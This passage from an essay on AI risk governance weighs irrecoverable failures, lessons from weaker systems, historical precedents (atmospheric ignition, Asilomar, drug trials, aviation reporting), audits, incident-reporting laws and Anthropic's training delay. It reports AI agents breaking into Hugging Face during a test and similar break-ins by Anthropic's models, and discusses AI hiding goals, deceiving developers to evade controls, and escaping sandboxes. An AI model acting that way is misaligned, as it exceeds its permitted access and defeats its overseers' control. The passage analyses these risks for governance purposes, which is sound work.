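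Slow adoption is less reassuring for some dangers than for others. In a reply called *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), noting that an attacker can use a new ability without waiting for a large organisation to change its habits. An AI that escaped from its developer would not have to wait either. They had also argued that AI's risks come mainly from its use in society rather than its development, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of unreleased models.

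In slides for his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan summarised the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "we have work to do but we're on track". The 2026 essay is more cautious. It says the change will not be smooth by default, and that schools, hospitals and power grids have weak defences against AI-assisted attacks. It recommends resilience, much as Wildavsky did, because restrictions on powerful models may delay their spread by only a few months. It cites the history of computer security, where defenders learned to use automated tools that found flaws far faster than any unaided person could. Resilience is a sensible approach to any attack that leaves most of society working, but it offers little protection against an AI that could defeat all the defences at once, a possibility that Narayanan and Kapoor largely reject.

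In *ASI existential risk*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2025) explains why people trust trial and error. For every case like asbestos or leaded petrol, he writes, there are thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. He expects the method to keep working for a while, but it depends on new abilities arriving slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Even informed people can fail to foresee a new ability. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander who had taught physics, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also thinks that alignment would not remove the danger, because powerful AI could help a small group design something like a deadly virus. An AI that did exactly what its user wanted could therefore still cause a failure from which nobody recovered.

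### How much carries over

Yudkowsky, Christiano and Marks agree that some failures would be final and that people can learn something from experiments on weaker systems. They disagree about how much of what people learn will still be true of AI that could overpower them. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can avoid having to find out, but their controls would need to keep working as systems improve, so their approach also depends on how well lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones.

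A simple calculation shows why the answer matters so much. Suppose that a plan for keeping a powerful AI under control depends on ten assumptions that nobody has tested in the dangerous situation, for example that the AI has not hidden its goals and that the shutdown mechanism will work. If each is 95% likely to be true, and they are independent of one another, the chance that all ten are true is

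0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

A plan that needs ten independent assumptions to hold, each 95% likely, would fail about 40% of the time. If work on weaker systems exposes half of the false assumptions in time to correct them, each assumption becomes 97.5% likely to hold, and the plan's chance of success rises to 78%. If that work exposes four-fifths of them, the chance rises to 90%. Yudkowsky in effect expects the chance of success to stay near the bottom of this range or below it, while Christiano and Marks think people can raise it considerably.

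The illustration's inputs are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If each assumption is only 90% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true falls to 35%. Real assumptions are also probably not independent. If all ten depended on whether the AI was trying to deceive people, they would tend to be true or false together, and the chance that all were true could instead be as high as 95%.

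A well-designed plan also has backups, so one false assumption need not be fatal. Many alignment failures might produce an AI that cheats or blunders without trying to seize power. A commenter on the original posting of *Irretrievability* thought the dispute depended on how often a failure would produce an AI that schemes for power. But backups are less useful against an opponent that looks for the weakest point than against a faulty valve, and the calculation covers only the assumptions somebody has thought of.

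It also covers only one try. If people face two separate critical tries, each with a 60% chance of success, they have a 36% chance of surviving both. Kokotajlo expects several such tries, because each generation of AI may help build the next, and even a well-aligned generation could make a mistake in building its successor. He put the chance that companies would fail under their current plans at perhaps 80 or 90%, mainly because they are racing each other and understand their systems poorly.

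A long series of tries does not make disaster certain if the risk falls fast enough. If the risk of disaster starts at 10% and halves with each generation of AI, the chance of never failing is about 81%, however many generations follow. With a constant 5% risk per generation, the chance of getting through fourteen generations is slightly less than half. Marks's hope that people will face only a few dangerous rounds before AI can manage the problem reliably is therefore important to his case.

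How much people learn in each round will also depend on how long it lasts. Even if people could learn nearly everything they need to know from weaker systems, a company that moves on after a few weeks will not have learned it. In 2026 the chief scientists of several leading AI companies signed a statement, which Jack Clark of Anthropic reproduced in full, warning that AI's abilities might grow faster than people's understanding of how to control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace AI development.

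Researchers could test part of this disagreement by using their work on each model to predict how the next one will behave, including which safeguards will hold. They would write down the predictions before training the new model, then count how many were right. A good record over many generations would be evidence for Christiano and Marks's view, and a poor one would support Yudkowsky's. But the record would include only models that people had survived, so it could not settle whether the predictions would hold for the first model able to overpower people.

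## Can people make a technology safe before anyone is hurt?

If an AI failure could be impossible to recover from, people would have to prevent it without having seen one. In other fields, scientists and regulators have sometimes acted before anyone was hurt. They calculated the risk, paused work, let a few people try the technology first or collected reports of near misses. Their success is hard to judge, because when nobody gets hurt, either the precaution worked or there was never much danger.

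### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, suggested that the bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released by this fusion could then make the surrounding air hot enough to fuse too, and the reaction could spread around the world. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* points out that nobody could settle this by experiment, because a bad result would have killed everyone.

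The physicists understood the physics well enough to calculate the answer. A fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it. Hans Bethe and others worked out that the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusing nitrogen could supply it, so the reaction would die out. The laboratory exploded the first bomb in July 1945.

It is less clear how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists needed to be that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1959 the novelist Pearl S. Buck recalled a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had led one of the project's laboratories. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the calculated risk had been above about three in a million, and it was slightly lower. Hans Bethe said in 1976 that there had never been such a figure, because ignition was "simply impossible". A risk of three in a million amounts to roughly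 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion or so people alive in 1945, hardly any of whom knew that anyone was considering it.

The successful test added little evidence because, by the exact version of the rule of three, one safe trial cannot rule out a risk as high as 95%. The calculation was far more informative and showed that the danger did not exist.

Calculations can also be wrong. In March 1954 American designers expected a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, to yield about six megatons. It yielded fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. When a calculated risk is as small as three in a million, a mistake in the calculation is usually the bigger worry.

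Physicists argued about acceptable risk again in 1999, before a new particle collider opened at Brookhaven in New York. One group calculated that the chance that the collider would produce a type of matter that could destroy the Earth was at most two in a hundred million, and called this limit safe. Adrian Kent replied that a risk at that limit would mean 120 expected deaths over ten years, and that nobody would allow an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. He wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to agree well in advance on how much risk was acceptable.

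AI researchers have no agreed limit on the risk and no accepted way to calculate it. In a survey that AI Impacts cited in 2023, the median AI researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 to 10%. That is at least 16,000 times Compton's limit, although it is an opinion rather than a calculation.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into live bacteria. Other biologists persuaded him not to, because the bacteria might escape from the laboratory and infect people. Nobody had been hurt, and biologists had no theory strong enough to calculate the risk.

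In 1974 a committee that Berg chaired for the US National Academy of Sciences asked biologists to suspend certain experiments. They did, including those who thought the pause unnecessary. The following February, scientists, lawyers and policymakers met at Asilomar, in California. They decided that most of the research could resume under strict guidelines, but that nobody should experiment with highly dangerous organisms or genes for toxins. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the work, made the guidelines a condition of funding.

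No epidemic followed, but that alone proves little. Better evidence is that the research stayed mostly safe as officials gradually relaxed many of the guidelines. If the guidelines had been preventing serious accidents, relaxing them should have made accidents more common. The ordinary experiments were therefore probably never very dangerous, though this doesn't show that the prohibited ones were safe.

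Paul Berg said in 2007 that he and other scientists had "overestimated the risks" of recombinant DNA, but that without data "it was sensible to choose the prudent approach". He was right, because their pause on experiments lasted less than a year and they could end it at any time, whereas an escaped disease might have been permanent. Pausing was also easier for them than for AI developers, because most of them were academics who relied on the same few funders. In 2023 prominent AI researchers signed an open letter asking for a pause on the most advanced AI, but no pause followed.

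### Letting a few people go first

Nobody can calculate whether a new drug is safe, so drug companies give it to a few people before they sell it to everyone. The American law that followed the thalidomide disaster led to a system of trials in stages:

- Tests on cells and animals look for obvious poisons and suggest a starting dose.
- Phase 1 gives the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, in rising doses.
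- Phase 2 gives it to as many as a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work.
- Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

Doctors and companies keep reporting a drug's harms after it goes on sale, because even a trial with thousands of patients can miss a rare harm.

Volunteers can still get hurt. In March 2006, at Northwick Park Hospital in London, researchers gave six healthy men an antibody called TGN1412, at about one five-hundredth of a dose that had not harmed monkeys. All six developed organ failure, though they survived. The researchers had treated the men about ten minutes apart, too quickly for the first man's reaction to warn them against treating the last. Investigators later advised giving a risky new drug to one person and waiting to see how they react before giving it to the next. With a long enough gap, TGN1412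 would probably have injured one man instead of six. This method would not protect later volunteers from harms that take years to appear, because no trial can wait that long between volunteers.

Unlike Asilomar, drug trials provide direct evidence that the precaution works. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. Most of the rest fail because they do not work well enough, but some injure volunteers and would have injured many more patients if companies had sold them without trials. Companies still learn from harm to people, but far fewer people are harmed. This is close to the sampling in small doses that Wildavsky recommended over "trial without error."

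### Reports of accidents that did not happen

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew thought their clearance to approach the airport allowed them to descend immediately. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a clearance in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

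The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic describes what went wrong. NASA's analysts warn the authorities about hazards and remove anything that would identify the person. In return, the FAA does not normally punish someone for an unintentional violation that they reported within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. People have sent in well over a million reports.

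Nobody knows how many lives the scheme has saved, because flying became safer for many other reasons too. Counting the reports doesn't help, since an increase could mean more danger or more honest reporting. The Virginia crash is better evidence of the scheme's value, because the danger was real, somebody had already noticed it, and a single message to TWA might have saved 92 people. The scheme also puts reports in front of analysts who were not in the cockpit, which is useful because people in experiments on near misses tended to treat a narrow escape as a success.

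### Testing and auditing AI

AI developers have borrowed precautions from all these fields, but their versions are newer and mostly weaker. Before releasing a model, the leading companies test whether it could help someone build a weapon or attack computers, and whether it deceives people. Government institutes also test some models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that British and American government testers found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. The testing clearly had an effect in these cases.

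Tests before release can come too late, however. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues therefore want outside auditors to examine whole companies, including the models they use only internally, their security and how they make safety decisions. The first of their four levels of audit matches the best current practice. At the second, which they recommend soon for the most advanced companies, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out the top two levels.

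In January 2026 most outside assessors still worked from public information. Companies that gave them more usually did so under private contracts and could influence what the assessors examined and published. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI, so they could benefit from a larger auditing industry. But earlier cases support their view that companies should not check their own work. The U.S. Radium Corporation, for example, commissioned an expert report on its factory and then gave officials a false version of it.

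Some companies have since given outsiders more access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says outside evaluators have begun work at the company with access similar to an employee's. The research organisation METR also reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

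Most of this remains voluntary in the United States. In September 2026 six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Federal legislation had largely stalled, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

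### Duties to report incidents

California and the European Union do require some AI developers to report incidents. California's law, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident:

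- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

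The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for the first report, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The duty began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

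These laws make it harder for a company to hide an injury, but they do much less to reveal near misses. The exceptions are California's fourth category and the EU code's rule on serious cybersecurity breaches, which can apply even if nobody is hurt. Lawyers could argue about whether an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face meets California's definition. NASA's analysts, by contrast, accept reports of even small mistakes. Unlike pilots, AI companies also get no protection from penalties in return for an honest report, although California does protect some employees from retaliation if they warn about serious dangers.

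Countries also need to share incident reports with each other, as Soviet secrecy about criticality accidents showed. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

He also argues that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with every regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but both think that liability alone is not enough. Courts usually act only after somebody has been hurt, and no court could compensate anyone for an AI failure that killed everyone.

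### Anthropic's delay

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that developers should improve AI's abilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting it from theft. He said the company was not responding to an incident or to any credible concern that one had occurred. ABC News reported that he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the progress by January.

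Few of the companies in this history made a sacrifice like this delay before an injury, a lawsuit or bad press forced them to. But the delay came only after the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's discovery of similar break-ins by its own models.

The six-week delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median postponement of two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues meanwhile.

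Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for research on improving AI's abilities until 14 days after training it. Lifland expects this promise to have a larger effect. He estimates that if Anthropic keeps doing this while AI takes over more of the research, it will delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland thinks this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

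Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that during the wait, researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Their results do not independently confirm Lifland's, since they used the same forecasting model.

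These figures measure how long the danger would be postponed, but not what Anthropic does with the time. Six weeks of security work could be worth far more than a three-day delay if it prevents a theft. Outsiders cannot easily check how Anthropic uses the time. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had merely finished one round of training and would have used its computers for something else anyway. Another replied that faking such a public pause would invite a whistleblower.

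Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects to the size of the commitments. He had compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the driver needs to stop. Whether or not stopping is right, the forecasts support his view that Anthropic's measures are small. The measures may matter mainly as a precedent, since they show that a leading company can hold back a model without waiting for an accident.

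### What AI can borrow from nuclear safety

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Many discuss an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and most of those conclude that governments should not simply copy it. Inspectors can detect uranium far more easily than software, private companies lead AI development, and no event has united governments about the dangers of AI the way Hiroshima did about the dangers of the bomb.

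Writers on safety rules within a single country are more optimistic. They recommend that AI developers adopt practices from nuclear power and aviation, such as deciding in advance which incidents to report and how much risk is acceptable. Some favour "affirmative safety", which requires a developer to show that its risks are below a set limit before proceeding. This puts the burden of proof on the company, as has been the case for American drug makers since 1938.

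Hatz concludes that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ, because it can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. She also relays a warning that nobody can observe what a different policy would have led to, since history happened only once.

Reactor engineers can estimate how often a pump fails and what happens when it does. AI developers who adopt affirmative safety can copy the engineers' procedure, but they have no comparable figures to put into it. Lifland says officials deciding whether to block a model will have to make contested judgment calls because the science of assessing AI risk is so immature.

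Stafford and colleagues modelled a race to develop AI. In their model, investing in safety sometimes increased the danger because it encouraged developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

### Could safety work make the worst failure worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that safety work may do harm by preventing early failures, because developers can then carry on until a much more powerful system fails. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall eventually and who asks a bystander for chalk when she is four feet above the ground. The chalk would improve her grip and let her climb higher, but she would then die when she fell instead of breaking a few bones, so the bystander should refuse.

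Their argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

If all four claims are true, people should not try to make AI safer. The philosophers present this as a puzzle because they know most readers will find the conclusion implausible. They define a "failure" as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. AI has caused nothing close to that so far, so anyone who acted on the argument would be accepting a huge disaster in the hope of avoiding a bigger one.

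A simple example shows when the argument works. Suppose developers build ten generations of AI. A failure in the first generation does one unit of damage, and the damage from a failure doubles with each generation. The example relaxes the first premise slightly, because all ten generations might pass without a failure. The table gives the expected damage under two assumptions about what happens after a failure.

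| Risk of failure in each generation | If the first failure ends AI development | If development continues after every failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 512 |
| 25% | 28 | 256 |
| 10% | 45 | 102 |
| 1% | 9 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 |

If the first failure ends development, halving the risk from 50% to 25% makes the expected damage more than five times worse. Developers would have to cut the risk to about 0.5% to bring the expected damage back to its original level. But if development continues after each failure, every reduction in risk lowers the expected damage.

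A climber who falls has to start again from the ground, but AI developers keep their models and knowledge after a failure. The Hugging Face incident, for example, delayed OpenAI's next model but did not stop it. A disaster that killed 10,000 people would surely cause a longer pause, though perhaps not a permanent one. The philosophers say that if they are right about one climb, they are right about every climb. That works only if each failure sends AI back to the bottom, and otherwise the second premise is doubtful.

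### Replies to the climbing argument

Optimists reject the first premise because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons for doubt. First, every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. Second, safety gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection because it requires more and more precision, whereas causing damage requires none. Third, if AI strengthens both attack and defence, the balance between them will fluctuate, and a brief period when attack is stronger could be enough for disaster.

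These are good reasons to expect failures, but they don't make failure certain. Fallible people have made flying far safer, for example. The comparison is imperfect, though, because even the worst plane crash kills a limited number of people, and the philosophers worry about harm that might have no limit.

Another reply is that people can make failures less harmful. The Lady Godiva burst at Los Alamos was far larger than the accident that killed Louis Slotin, but nobody was seriously hurt because the operators were at a safe distance. The larger failure did less harm, contrary to the second premise.

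The philosophers answer that such measures can also spread failures out in time, which is dangerous if damage grows quickly. In the example above, a failure certain to come in the fifth generation does 16 units of damage, while one equally likely to come in the third or the seventh does 34 on average. But they concede that giving the climber handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, since handles make a fall less likely and give her something to grab on the way down. Much AI safety work resembles these handles. For example, a barrier between test computers and the internet makes an escape harder and limits what an escaped agent can reach.

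A third group of replies concerns what happens after the first failure. One is that people may learn more from a serious failure than from a mild one. Cappelen and colleagues respond that institutions may be too slow to apply the lesson before the next failure. That is plausible, but it weakens their own case, because if people learn little from failures, an early one will not protect them from later ones.

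They also consider a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If only the village can be saved, saving it is obviously right, even though the first successful attack will then be bigger. They accept this, but reply that nobody can be sure an AI catastrophe will happen regardless of what people do. If AI seems safe, it may also attract more investment, which could bring the catastrophe sooner.

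The argument's best point is about investment, and it holds even if failure isn't certain. Brundage and colleagues promote audits partly because they would give investors and customers the confidence to adopt AI more widely. An audit that only reassures customers helps developers take greater risks, but an audit can prevent this if it has the power to stop a release.

Amodei's proposal faces the same difficulty. He proposes that governments block models whose abilities pass certain thresholds unless safety and security have improved enough. Companies could continue as soon as they satisfied the regulator, so the rule would protect people only if the regulator could tell whether the improvements were real. Lifland would instead limit the computing power companies use for AI research, which would slow them down even if everyone were wrong about how well the safeguards worked.
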